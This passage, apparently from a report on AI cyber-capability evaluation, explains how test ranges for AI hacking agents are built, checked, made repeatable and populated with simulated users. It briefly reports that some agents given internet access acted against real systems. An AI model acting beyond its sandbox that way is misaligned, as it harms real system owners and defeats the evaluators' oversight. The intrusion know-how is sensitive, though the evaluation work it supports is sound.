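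The builder then installs the systems in containers or on virtual machines. A mistake at this step usually keeps software from starting. In *ScenarioForge*, Acosta, Kotal and Piplai (2026) started 100 networks designed with their generator, and seven failed at first. One worked on a second try, and six needed replacement containers.

Next, the builder sets up firewalls to allow only the connections each segment needs. Acosta and colleagues check that permitted connections succeed and forbidden ones fail. Testing only the permitted ones would not reveal a firewall that lets everything through. Testing the forbidden ones too might still have missed the router fault on Zero Energy, which let disguised connections through.

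The builder must also decide whether to plant an attack path. A builder who plants one knows that the goal is reachable and can define milestones along the way. Without a planted path, as on Zero Energy, a failed attempt may mean either that the agent is weak or that the network is secure. The usual mistake in planting a path is to leave a shortcut, which the builder can detect when an agent reaches the goal without passing the milestones. *RangeFactory* guarantees one working route through each of its networks but does not claim that it is the only one.

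The main choice in instrumenting a range is whether to trust the agent's own output or look for evidence on the target. Liu and colleagues took the second approach, with software that checks each reported success against the state of the running system. When Singer and colleagues analysed failed attempts, they searched the output of the agent's commands for keywords from a reference solution. They also reviewed the logs by hand, because an agent that took a different route could have succeeded without producing those keywords.

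Human testers should then attack the range, because every agent would fail on a broken range, just as on a very hard one. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the security company SpecterOps, says that the company's scenarios come from attacks its staff have carried out for clients, and that each has a known path to completion. AISI thanks SpecterOps for designing and building the ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks. One tester can follow the known path to confirm that it works, and another who hasn't seen the solution can show whether the clues are sufficient.

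Finally, the builder saves snapshots and starts several copies. A snapshot taken too early may capture the network while its services are still starting. If the reset between attempts is incomplete, an agent may find a tool or an open connection left by an earlier attempt. Copies can also interfere with one another. Acosta and colleagues had to fix faults in their emulator that could make containers from different sessions collide or start with empty storage. Results that get worse as more copies run are a sign of such interference.

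Much of the work of building a range is writing set-up scripts. Teams often rewrite these scripts for each new benchmark, according to UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*. The institute released the Inspect Cyber software to give teams a standard way to write them.

### Why AISI chose virtual machines

AISI's testing software, Inspect, already worked with containers. Ghanem says the institute could have added tools that imitate firewalls between containers, but would still have had trouble running operating systems other than Linux and setting up realistic network monitoring. A Windows domain controller, for instance, can't run in a container that shares its server's Linux kernel.

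AISI instead installed hypervisors, programs that create and run virtual machines, on powerful dedicated servers. The range's computers are these virtual machines. Ghanem says this setup gives his team deep control over the network, lets it use almost any operating system, and provides a fairly safe place to run off-the-shelf software with known flaws. At the time of his 2025 talk, the team worked mainly with Proxmox, a widely used hypervisor package.

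Ghanem calls the arrangement nested virtualisation, a term that usually means running virtual machines inside another virtual machine. A builder who does this can copy or save the whole network by copying or saving the outer machine. Dedicated servers help because a rented cloud server is normally a virtual machine already, and the provider may not allow customers to run more virtual machines inside it.

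Virtual machines need more memory than containers and take longer to start, so UK AISI still uses both. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* offers Docker Compose, a simple way to run several containers, for getting started; Kubernetes, which manages containers on a larger scale, for more complex environments; and Proxmox, which runs virtual machines, for high-risk tests.

### Checking for a route with an attack graph

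When a program generates hundreds of networks, a person can't attack each one to find out whether a route exists. One common alternative is to draw an attack graph, which Singer and colleagues define as *G* = (*S*, *A*, *S*₀, *S*g). *S* is a set of states, each describing what the attacker has gained so far, and *A* is the set of actions that lead from one state to another. *S*₀ contains the starting states and *S*g the goals. A successful attack is a sequence of states, joined by actions, that includes every goal.

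The firm with four hosts from the first section gives a small example. These are the actions on the successful route:

| Action | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the forgotten page | Connection to the web server | Commands on the web server |
| Use the configuration mistake | Commands on the web server | Administrator's rights there |
| Open the settings file | Administrator's rights there | Credential for the file server |
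| Log in to the file server | Commands on the web server and the credential | The firm's documents |
| Read the handover note | The firm's documents | A working account |
| Log in to the domain controller | The account and a connection to the inner segment | Control of the domain |

A checking program starts with the attacker's initial access, a connection to the web server. It repeatedly adds everything the attacker could gain from what has already been collected, and stops when there is nothing more to add. If the final collection includes control of the domain, there is a route. If a set-up script failed to copy the handover note, for example, the fifth action would be impossible, the search would stop at the firm's documents, and the program would reject the network.

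This check depends on the list of actions being right. It can't find a route that nobody listed, and it assumes that an attacker never loses anything already gained, although an exploit can crash the server it is meant to take over. Skandylas and Asplund (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios*. Their method guarantees a solution in simulation, but on virtual machines the guarantee holds only if every exploit works and none disables a host or connection.

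Irregular, a company that tests AI models, uses a related diagram called an attack tree to record what each step of its *CyScenarioBench* scenarios requires.

### What generators can produce

Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues presented an early generator in *Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)* (2017). A user writes constraints, such as a machine with a flaw that gives a remote attacker an ordinary user's access, and SecGen randomly picks an operating system, services, accounts and weaknesses that satisfy them. According to *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments* (2022), universities have taught with SecGen, and a UK-wide competition used it. That paper says SecGen builds networks, whereas Skandylas and Asplund say it makes a single machine. Neither source describes it planning a route across several hosts. *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (2020)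 presents a language for describing whole networks and checking them before deployment, but leaves built-in attack trees for future work.

Skandylas and Asplund generate both the network and the route. Their program passes a description of the network to Alloy, a tool that lists every arrangement consistent with a set of logical rules. The description might specify three subsystems and require a login service to accompany the other two. The program finds 15,552 possible networks with five subsystems and about 11.5 million with twelve.

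The program then adds locks and keys, an idea borrowed from video games. It locks some connections at a router, which splits the network into parts. It places the attacker and the key, such as a login credential, in the same part. It then opens the lock, treats the joined parts as one, and repeats the process for the next lock. The attacker can therefore always reach a key before needing it. Networks with more locks and objectives take more steps to solve, but the paper does not report whether people or AI agents find them harder.

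*RangeFactory* builds networks from applications with real vulnerabilities. Its AI agents first attacked 257 vulnerable applications one at a time, succeeded on 239, and recorded what each attack required and what it gave the attacker. The program then joined the applications into chains of three. It rejected a chain if, for example, the first flaw only let the attacker read files and the second required the ability to run commands. Of 23,789 proposed combinations, 1,840 passed. An agent with instructions for every step then attacked the resulting networks and completed 1,148 of them. These cover 287 different chains, each placed in networks of four sizes.

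Requiring an agent to complete the attack was a much stricter test than checking that everything was running. In a sample of 200 candidates, 190 started correctly, but the agent completed only 89 on its first try and another 31 after a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. Checking only the services would have accepted the other 70, whose attack routes were unproven. However, the stricter test also rejects some networks that are hard but solvable. A stronger model, Kimi-K3, retried 150 rejected networks and completed 12. Excluding such networks may make agents look more capable than they would on an unfiltered set.

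Other generators use a language model to write the description of the network. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) covers ARCeR, in which several agents take a request in plain language, read documentation, write the configuration and deploy the range. *AgentCyTE* (2025) has the model write in a fixed format that a program can check, and uses a feedback loop to refine the result.

The ScenarioForge results show how much the program around a model matters. When asked directly for 50 network designs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced four that the emulator could build and another 35 that loaded but contained no computers. With a worked example, lists of permitted terms and advice on containers, it produced 41 that could be built. Inside ScenarioForge, which matches each request to software in its catalogue and repairs errors, it got all 50 right. Qwen3.8, a much smaller open model, also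 got all 50 right inside ScenarioForge. This test didn't include starting the networks, though, and seven of those 100 designs failed when Acosta and colleagues started them.

They also deployed 226 larger exercises, and all of them passed their checks. But the program automatically tries only some kinds of step, such as logging in to a challenge host. It leaves attacks on the vulnerable hosts, which account for just over half of the 867 steps, to whoever takes the exercise. The perfect score is therefore more comparable to the 190 networks that started correctly in the *RangeFactory* sample than to the 120 that an agent completed.

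ScenarioForge and *RangeFactory* both draw on Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable software packaged in containers. This gives them hundreds of real flaws, but their ranges also have the limits that led AISI to reject containers. Although the combinations of flaws are new, a model may have learned during training how to exploit each one.

### MHBench and Incalmo

MHBench runs its networks on virtual machines, and most of the networks have 22 to 50 hosts. Singer and colleagues designed 10 of them by hand. Some follow standard shapes, such as a star or a chain, and others are based on real attacks. One is a 50-host replica of the Equifax network from which attackers stole the credit-reporting company's data in 2017.

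A program generated the other 30. It creates two to four network segments, makes one external and connects them at random. Each segment gets 7 to 15 hosts, and 30 per cent of the hosts outside the external segment become goals. The program then draws a path from the attacker to every goal. For each move between hosts, it picks a vulnerability or a configuration mistake, such as a password stored as plain text. Where the attacker needs more rights on a host, it adds a flaw that grants them. A separate program checks that a valid path leads to every goal. Connected segments allow all traffic in both directions, so they are less restrictive than a company's would be.

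The best of the first agents tested on MHBench reached a goal in only 3 of the 40 networks. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, issued its own commands, and had a prompt that Singer's group wrote with an expert at an AI company. In the two networks the researchers studied most closely, 47 to 90 per cent of the actions such agents took, depending on the model, were unrelated to any step of the solution. The agents also made mistakes in exploits they had been right to try, and their records filled up with long command output.

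Incalmo handles most of this detailed work for the model. The model chooses among five tasks: scan a network, move to another host, gain more rights, search a host for information, and copy data out. Ordinary programs carry out the chosen task. To move to another host, for example, a program looks up the target's known weaknesses, finds a matching exploit in a library and runs it. Incalmo also keeps a database of what the agent has discovered, uses an attack graph to suggest routes, and maintains connections to the hosts the agent controls.

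On the Equifax replica, Sonnet 4 first requested a scan, which found vulnerable web servers. It took over one that yielded nothing useful, then another where a search found login credentials for the databases. The model instructed Incalmo to take over the databases and copy out their contents. Incalmo determined that it could move the data to a web server and download it from there.

With this help, Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, though success was leniently defined as reaching at least one goal in any of five attempts. The model reached a goal in all five attempts in 28 networks, but it reached every goal in only 9, even with the five attempts combined. In the three networks where it failed, it needed to scan from both outside and inside, and it did not seem to understand that the two scans could give different results, which is the kind of reasoning a segmented network should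 test.

The researchers then removed parts of Incalmo on 10 of the networks, and the five tasks turned out to matter most. When they replaced these with 19 smaller tasks, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit, but kept the database and the attack graph, none of the 10 models reached a goal in any network. When they kept the five tasks but denied the models direct use of the database and the graph, the models succeeded in one to five fewer networks than with the full system.

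The score of 37 out of 40 measures the model and Incalmo together. The same group wrote Incalmo and the benchmark, and Incalmo's exploit library covers flaws that the benchmark uses, including the one from the Equifax attack. The result shows that a model from 2025 could plan an intrusion if reliable tools carried it out, but not that the model could write or adapt the exploits itself.

The newest models in the study, Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025. Models from 2026 have completed attacks across several hosts without Incalmo. On the *RangeFactory* networks, Kimi-K3 completed 15.4 per cent of the chains when given only an address and an objective, and 55.7 per cent when also given the layout, the vulnerable services and any credentials it needed. UK AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and another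 range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

These figures come from different networks with different definitions of success, so they can't be compared with Sonnet 4's 3 out of 40. They also don't show whether a 2026 model would still benefit from Incalmo. Peng and colleagues found that two general coding agents with simple prompts beat most of the 13 specialised hacking agents in their comparison. This suggests that help like Incalmo's is becoming less important, but their tests used puzzles rather than networks.

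### Do generated networks make sense as a whole?

Ghanem objects that generated ranges combine weaknesses from a stock list without a coherent story. He says they lack links such as a suspicious-looking PDF in one part of the network that reveals how another part is built. He considers this very hard to arrange unless somebody designs the range as a whole. Without such links, the agent never has to read a document, realise that it matters and remember it for later, as it did with the handover note in the four-host example.

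The objection holds for most of the recent generators. A password found on one MHBench host may open another, as may a key in one of Skandylas and Asplund's networks, but the agent can use either without understanding anything about the organisation. *RangeFactory* mainly links hosts by position, so that taking over one makes the next reachable. It can also surround them with other business systems, which make the task harder but are there as background rather than as sources of clues. As the network grew from about 7 visible hosts to about 50, success rates fell by roughly 10 percentage points and the median number of tool calls rose by 51 to 74 per cent.

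ScenarioForge comes closest to what Ghanem wanted, because the agent has to carry information from one host to another. It can place chat transcripts, support tickets and operations notes on hosts and make later steps depend on them. In one exercise, the participant starts with a chat service used by the operations staff, which provides access to a second host. The participant then gives a file from that host to a program on a third host, and the program returns the address of a fourth. In another exercise, the participant combines evidence from a bounced email, a mailbox and a mail-security report to produce a secret.

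However, these documents come from a catalogue of 85 small programs, and the links between them are specific items such as a file, an address or a credential. The published checks confirm that each item is in place, but they do not test whether the chat transcript and the support tickets describe the same company, or whether notes on different hosts contradict each other. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* warns of this problem in generated ranges, which may be "structurally correct but substantively limited".

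Acosta and colleagues did not run hacking agents on their exercises, so nobody knows whether the documents affect how well agents perform. An evaluator could test this by running the same agent with a full chat transcript and then with only the one credential it contains. If the success rate stayed the same, the rest of the conversation added nothing to the test.

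## How realistic can a range be and still be repeatable?

A company's network changes often as staff install updates, move files and restart servers, so an attack that fails on Monday may work on Tuesday. An evaluator wants a range to resemble such a network, but also wants every attempt to start from the same state, so that differences in the results come from the agent. How much these aims conflict depends on which features of a real network the builder reproduces.

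### Kinds of realism

Running the software versions that companies use gives the agent real flaws to exploit and error messages to interpret. It also makes the results less repeatable, because an exploit that corrupts a program's memory may take over a server in one attempt and crash it in the next. A realistic network topology forces the agent to attack some hosts through others, but it adds little variation because the firewall rules are the same every time.

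Configuration history is what years of small changes leave behind, like the forgotten web page and the departed administrator's account in the four-host example. Another example comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which people and AI agents looked for weaknesses in a live university network. Six of the ten professionals found a flaw in the built-in remote-management controller of a Dell server with a modern web interface. None found the same flaw in an older controller, because their browsers rejected its outdated encryption and they gave up. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, worked from the command line and got in. A builder who starts from clean installations probably wouldn't think to include such a machine. A snapshot keeps this kind of history the same between attempts, but two builders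 would invent different histories.

Realistic data and documents make the agent search and judge what matters. They also make the results depend partly on luck, even if the range never changes. An agent may finish early in one attempt because it happens to open a useful handover note among its first ten files, but read 3,000 files in another attempt and run out of budget.

Defences add the risk of getting caught, but they are hard to hold constant. Human defenders tire and learn, and antivirus programs normally download new detection rules every day. Blocking these downloads keeps the test repeatable, but the antivirus program becomes increasingly outdated. Simulated staff also add variation if they log in at different times in each attempt.

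In a larger range, the AI has more to search and more components can break. Each attempt also takes longer and costs more, so the evaluator can run fewer of them.

### Why realism can make a range easier

The university network had about 8,000 hosts in 12 segments, and the university scanned it every month for known weaknesses. All ten professionals still found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system, in about ten hours of active work each. Together they found 49 vulnerabilities. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the rest were each found by only one or two people. People on this network could miss nearly all the vulnerabilities and still take control of a system, whereas a range with a single planted path would have stopped anyone who missed a step.

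A larger network is more likely to contain a host that the agent could exploit, but the extra hosts help the agent only to the extent that it can search them. Suppose one host in 100 has an exploitable flaw. A network of 20 hosts then has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one such host (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a network of 500 has a 99 per cent chance. But if the agent's budget allows it to examine only 50 hosts, its chance of finding one in the larger network is about 39 per cent.

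The added hosts also need weaknesses of their own. On *RangeFactory*'s networks, the additional business systems were only background, and success rates fell as the networks grew. If a builder adds old, neglected machines instead, success rates could rise.

### What a repeatable attempt needs

To make a range repeatable, the builder can start with snapshots, but has to take and restore them for the whole network together. By default, a Windows computer changes the password it shares with the domain controller every 30 days. If the builder restores an old snapshot of the computer but not of the domain controller, the passwords may no longer match.

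Clocks cause similar trouble. Active Directory normally rejects a login when two computers' clocks differ by more than five minutes. If some restored machines keep the time of the snapshot and others update to the current time, logins fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Certificates and trial licences can also expire. One remedy is a time server inside the range that starts every attempt at the same date. The builder also has to switch off automatic updates, or the software versions will change between attempts.

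A program can generate restart times and other random events from a seed, a number that produces the same sequence each time. The model's own randomness is harder to control because the model chooses its words partly by chance, but that randomness is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Web access adds variation from outside the range, because an agent may find a page that did not exist during its previous attempt. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access to match what an attacker would have, then restricted that access after some agents acted against real systems.

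Health checks confirm that the range works before and during an attempt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts on Zero Energy before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The success rate is 100 per cent if the stopped attempt is left out and 92 per cent if it counts as a failure. Leaving it out is reasonable if the agent didn't cause the fault, but if an agent crashes a service, that should count against it. The evaluator therefore needs to set a rule for exclusions before seeing any results, and to keep logs that show what failed first. *Equipment Testing Environment (ETE) Specification*, a US Energy Department document on repeatable tests of industrial equipment, also calls for enough data to reconstruct the timeline of an attack.

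### A frozen range and one that keeps changing

Suppose an agent attacks the four-host firm 40 times on a frozen range and succeeds half the time. The standard error of its success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 8 percentage points.

Now suppose that services restart at random, which can cut the agent off from the file server mid-search. The evaluator sets up five copies of the range, each with its own restart schedule, and runs eight attempts on each. The agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time under a lucky schedule and 20 per cent under an unlucky one. Both kinds are equally common, so its true average is still 50 per cent. But four of the five copies may have unlucky schedules, and further attempts on those copies would not correct the imbalance.

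For *m* schedules with *k* attempts on each, the standard error is √(*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*)). *B* is the variance in success rate between schedules, here 0.3² = 0.09. *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across schedules, here 0.16, where *p* is the success rate on a given schedule.

| Test | Attempts | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen range | 40 | 8 |
| Five schedules, 8 attempts on each | 40 | 15 |
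| Five schedules, 16 attempts on each | 80 | 14 |
| A new schedule for every attempt | 40 | 8 |

Doubling the number of attempts barely reduces the uncertainty if they reuse the same five schedules. Using a new schedule for each attempt brings the uncertainty back to that of the frozen range, and the result then covers many conditions instead of one.

An evaluator comparing two models can also run both from the same starting states. Suppose a weaker model succeeds 20 points less often than the first under either kind of schedule, which means 60 per cent of the time under one and never under the other. If each model gets 40 attempts on its own five schedules, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 21 points, as large as the gap itself. If both face the same five schedules from the same snapshots, the effect of which schedules were drawn cancels out and the standard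 error falls to about 8 points. In practice it would cancel only partly, because a restart after 40 minutes may interrupt one model at a critical moment and the other while it is doing something unimportant.

Published results often rest on few attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The standard error of that 30-point difference is about 21 points even if the range was identical every time, so the improvement could easily be chance. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would still complete 12 attempts out of 12 in about one in 20 such tests.

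AISI has released software that helps with both problems. Its optstop tool runs more attempts where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. Its HiBayES framework analyses results that vary at several levels, such as attempts within schedules.

### Private and public ranges

An evaluator who follows all these steps can repeat a test on the same range. It is harder for another team to get a similar result on its own copy of the range, and some systems are difficult to copy at all. *CTI-Driven Cyber Range Scenario* (2026), a thesis that rebuilds an attack on the safety system of an industrial plant, had to balance realism against the difficulty of reproducing proprietary equipment.

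Secrecy is the more common obstacle. A private range keeps its solution out of training data, but outsiders can't check whether the network had an unintended shortcut or the scoring was too generous. Outsiders learned of the router fault on Zero Energy because AISI disclosed it. Anyone can inspect a public range, but its solutions tend to end up online, as happened with the training labs.

A private range isn't entirely private when the model runs on its developer's servers. Everything the agent reads on the range passes through those servers, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to train on it.

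Evaluators can let others check a range without publishing it while it is still in use. Two institutes that already work together could run each other's ranges, as AISI and CAISI might, having worked together to evaluate the model Kimi K3. They could also buy the same ready-made range from a supplier such as SpecterOps, which offers dozens and can run several copies at once. An evaluator could also publish a range and its logs after retiring it, so that outsiders could check old results without spoiling new tests.

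### How a fixed range ages

A range can get easier even if nobody changes it. Suppose its builder installs every available update in January and takes a snapshot. By December, researchers will have published new flaws in the same software, some with working exploits. The fully updated PC that was a dead end in the four-host example could now be the quickest way in. An agent can exploit these flaws if it has web access or if its model's training data includes them.

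Results on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, give an idea of how much familiarity with older vulnerabilities might raise scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that it scored only 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Familiarity may explain much of the gap, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit.

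Rerunning an older model helps to separate the ageing of a range from progress in AI. If an old model with web access does better on the same range than it did a year earlier, newly published flaws are a likely reason. Without web access, the model can't look up those flaws, so an unchanged score would not show that the range is still as hard for models trained later. AISI used GPT-5.6 Sol as a control on Zero Energy, and the model failed every attempt, so the range was probably not one that any capable model would find easy.

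Installing the latest updates fixes newly discovered vulnerabilities but also changes the test, so the evaluator has to run some of the same models on both versions to learn how the scores compare. Restoring the old snapshot instead keeps the scores nominally comparable, but the network becomes less and less like one that a careful company would run.

### Controlled comparison or live networks?

Evaluators who favour controlled tests want to know what caused a difference in the results. Peng and colleagues chose puzzles to limit the chance that models had seen them in training, and ran every agent with the same model. When they removed the reference library from an agent called Cruiser and tested it again, its score rose from 42 to 57. Another agent's score rose from 83 to 90 without its library. They found in the logs that the libraries often misled the agents by supplying information that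 didn't fit the target. If the network had changed between tests, they couldn't have been confident that the libraries had lowered the scores.

Lin and colleagues' results are the best evidence for the strongest opposing view, that only live networks are informative, though they don't go that far themselves. ARTEMIS running GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of the Cybench puzzles, and CyAgent, a simpler agent using the same model, solved 45.9 per cent. The researchers attributed the difference to chance. On the university network, however, where they scored each vulnerability for its difficulty and severity, ARTEMIS got 53.2 points and CyAgent 19.4. CyAgent declared itself finished in under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept working for the full ten.

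Incalmo did even worse on the live network. Running GPT-5, it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid task plan. It had helped Sonnet 4 reach a goal in 37 of MHBench's 40 networks. The tests used different models and had different aims, so comparing them can't show how much MHBench overstated Incalmo's ability, but the results suggest that a tool's success on networks built by its own designers may not carry over to other networks.

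The live test had artificial conditions too. The participants had student accounts and were not allowed to deceive staff or do anything destructive. A researcher watched every agent and could stop it, and the university's IT staff approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The test had too few participants for reliable statistical comparisons. The university fixed all the flaws before publication, so a newer model would face a different network.

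*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a June 2026 case study by the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, also argues for testing outside the laboratory. It warns that synthetic environments give "a limited understanding of real-world use" and that a high score may not translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. Over a month, teams from nine government organisations used AI to scan public government code and identified 407 weaknesses, spending £13,000 on model use. Some weaknesses were less serious than they seemed because other safeguards already covered them, which a range without those safeguards would not reveal.

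However, the teams examined code and did not attack a live network, so their results provide little evidence about whether an agent could complete an intrusion. The case study does not dismiss laboratory work, and reports that the project supported an earlier AISI finding that many models perform similarly at scanning code when the software around them is well designed.

Some tests combine real systems with fixed tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware and must meet set objectives. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any in the hardest group. Lin and colleagues want to build working copies of whole environments, which would let them repeat their tests after the original flaws are gone.

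## How are users and everyday activity simulated?

A copy of a company's network with nobody working on it lacks much of what an intruder relies on. When an employee logs in to a Windows computer, their credentials can stay in its memory, where an attacker with administrator rights may be able to steal them. Staff also leave documents, browsing histories and emails, and their mistakes produce error messages that reveal how systems connect. GOAD includes imitation users for this reason.

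Everyday activity also affects whether anyone notices the intruder. *Simulate user activity with the GHOSTS framework*, an introduction from the Belgian laboratory Cylab, points out that an attack is trivial to detect without background noise because it is the only real activity on the network. But normal activity can also help expose an attack, since a login at three in the morning looks odd only if the account's owner usually logs in at nine. The Last Ones had no active defenders, so simulated staff could have affected an agent there only by leaving things for it to find or by getting in its way.

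### The DARPA evaluations and LARIAT

Researchers first simulated user activity on a large scale to test intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared such systems for DARPA in 1998 and 1999. It needed ordinary traffic as well as attacks, because with attacks alone, a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Recordings from a real network would have exposed private information, so the laboratory studied the traffic between an Air Force base and the internet and imitated it on a fictional base called Eyrie.

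*Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, describes the 1999 evaluation. Scripted users browsed the web, answered email, transferred files, and wrote and compiled code, producing traffic that appeared to come from hundreds of people. Five weeks of this traffic were mixed with more than 200 attacks of 58 types. More than 160 sites downloaded data from the 1998 and 1999 evaluations.

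In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh objected that nobody had shown that this traffic resembled real traffic. The laboratory reported that the words in its emails had the same statistics as those in real emails. But it scored detectors partly on their false alarms, and McHugh found no evidence that they would raise as many on the synthetic traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of "crud", such as oddly fragmented packets and sudden floods of messages from faulty software. Harmless packets like these can look suspicious, and McHugh saw no sign that the laboratory had considered including them.

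The traffic was also light for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. McHugh calculated average rates of about 9 to 51 kilobits per second on four sample days, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, the detectors might have raised ten times as many with that much traffic.

A single machine also generated all of the base's background traffic while posing as many hosts with different operating systems. The only attacks on these imaginary hosts were scans that needed no reply. An AI agent on such a network would see traffic from these hosts all day but could not break into any of them because they did not exist.

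McHugh argued that anyone who builds an artificial environment has to show that it didn't affect the outcome, for example with a pilot study, but he did not conclude that the results were wrong. Haines and colleagues later listed the low traffic volume and the simple network among the evaluation's limits.

Lincoln Laboratory then turned its traffic generator into a reusable testbed, LARIAT, released in 2002. The operator chooses a profile that gives the expected number of user sessions for each 15 minutes of the day. LARIAT writes a script for every session, with random pauses between commands and between keystrokes. It cleans up after each run so that the next can start from the same state. LARIAT made it much easier to test a detector under several kinds of traffic, but somebody still had to show that a profile matched a real network.

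### Replayed and statistical traffic

The simplest way to fill a network is to record real traffic and replay it with the addresses changed to fit. Replay preserves the crud that McHugh found missing. However, the network's own computers didn't generate the traffic, so they hold no record of the activity behind it. A PC that seems to have been browsing all morning will have no browsing history, and the file server will have no record of the documents it apparently sent. An agent that breaks into either machine could notice this at once. Replayed traffic also can't react to the agent, so the recorded mail keeps flowing even if the agent shuts down the mail server.

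Statistical generators produce new activity from patterns in real behaviour. *D2U* (2021), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, tests several ways to do this. One is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each action depends only on the action before it. If employees open a document 30 per cent of the time after closing an email, the simulated user does the same. The results were best when the program also set how long each action lasted and took account of the time of day.

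A Markov chain can reproduce how often users do each activity without giving the simulated user any purpose. For example, the document that follows an email may be unrelated to it. An agent that reads both could notice this, but a detector that only counts connections would not.

*LEGION* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate attacks, gives each simulated employee a role with its own daily and weekly rhythm. A few people account for much of the activity, as in most organisations. LEGION also generates harmless events that resemble attacks, so an agent that flags every suspicious pattern will raise many false alarms. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) recommends including harmless anomalies like these and, where possible, using real logs to design simulated users and check their behaviour. McHugh called for similar validation about 25 years earlier.

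If a generator only writes logs without carrying out the actions they describe, a defender can read the logs, but an attacker has nothing to break into. Droids, described in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026), carries out the actions. Its simulated users fetch web pages and files from servers at partly random times, so the servers record the visits. Its simulated attackers are built from the same random components, which makes them harder to identify by timing alone.

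### Scripted users and GHOSTS

GHOSTS, a free framework from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (CMU SEI), simulates employees by operating the programs they use. It opens the computer's own browser, enters text and clicks on links, because Updyke, Dobson and colleagues (2018), in *GHOSTS in the Machine*, expected experienced trainees to notice if software requested web pages without opening a browser. GHOSTS also runs commands, sends email and saves office documents. Its simulated users leave browsing histories and files behind, as real employees do.

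During one military exercise, GHOSTS ran 100 simulated users for a total of 34,579 hours. These users performed 1.65 million operations, or about 48 per user per hour. Participants in three such exercises rated the exercises as highly realistic, but only 22 of the 62 participants returned the survey. The ratings covered each exercise as a whole, and nobody tested whether participants could tell a simulated employee from a real one.

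An AI agent that takes over one of these computers can see more than a trainee who only watches the network. According to CMU SEI's *Quick Start*, the operator installs two things on each simulated user's machine, a GHOSTS program and a driver that lets software control the browser. An agent could find both, along with a settings file that gives the address of the controlling server. In the 2018 exercise, the programs exchanged 3.7 million messages with that server, more than twice the number of operations the simulated users performed. A builder can rename the files and move the control traffic to a separate network. Either way, the agent must not be able to reach the controlling server, because it could then control the simulated users, which would give it a route into the network that no real company would have.

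*Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* (Dey, Costé and colleagues, 2021) proposes operating each workstation with an external agent that combines fixed rules with deep learning. This could avoid leaving a control program on the workstation for an intruder to find.

Realistic simulated users also need more computing power. GHOSTS has a lighter version that generates network and file activity without opening applications, and one host can run 100 to 500 or more of these simulated users. CMU SEI suggests this version for machines that participants won't use directly. An AI intruder may take over any machine it can reach, so the lighter version is best kept for hosts outside the part of the network under attack.

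Even simulated users that operate real programs can look artificial in network traffic. *PHASE* (Lamp, Hiser and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on connection logs from three terms at a university, labelling desktops and laptops as human and devices such as printers, thermostats and servers as non-human. The classifiers were 94 to 97 per cent accurate. The researchers then tested a widely used set of scripted users from the US research organisation MITRE, keeping the default settings. These users averaged between 0.24 and 0.31, depending on the classifier, on a scale where 0.5 or more means probably human. The average rose on all three classifiers when the users took an hour's break after a random number of tasks.

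The low score may be partly due to the machines the scripted users ran on. These were virtual machines with a server edition of Linux, and the classifiers had learned to label servers and experimental virtual machines as non-human. An agent in a range would struggle to use this method because it needs a full day of traffic from each computer. The agent could find out more quickly whether the users are scripted by looking at the computer's files and running programs.

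Scripted users can also fall for tricks. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) uses GHOSTS to simulate five roles in an industrial company, two of them victims of the attack. In *ACTING* (2026), simulated users respond to deception according to profiles such as "basic" or "advanced" IT user. An evaluator could use such users to test whether an agent can get in by email, a step that AISI skips by giving the agent a foothold. But the builder decides how gullible the users are, so the agent's chance of getting in would depend largely on that setting, and the result would be weak evidence of how often it could fool real employees.

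### Users driven by language models

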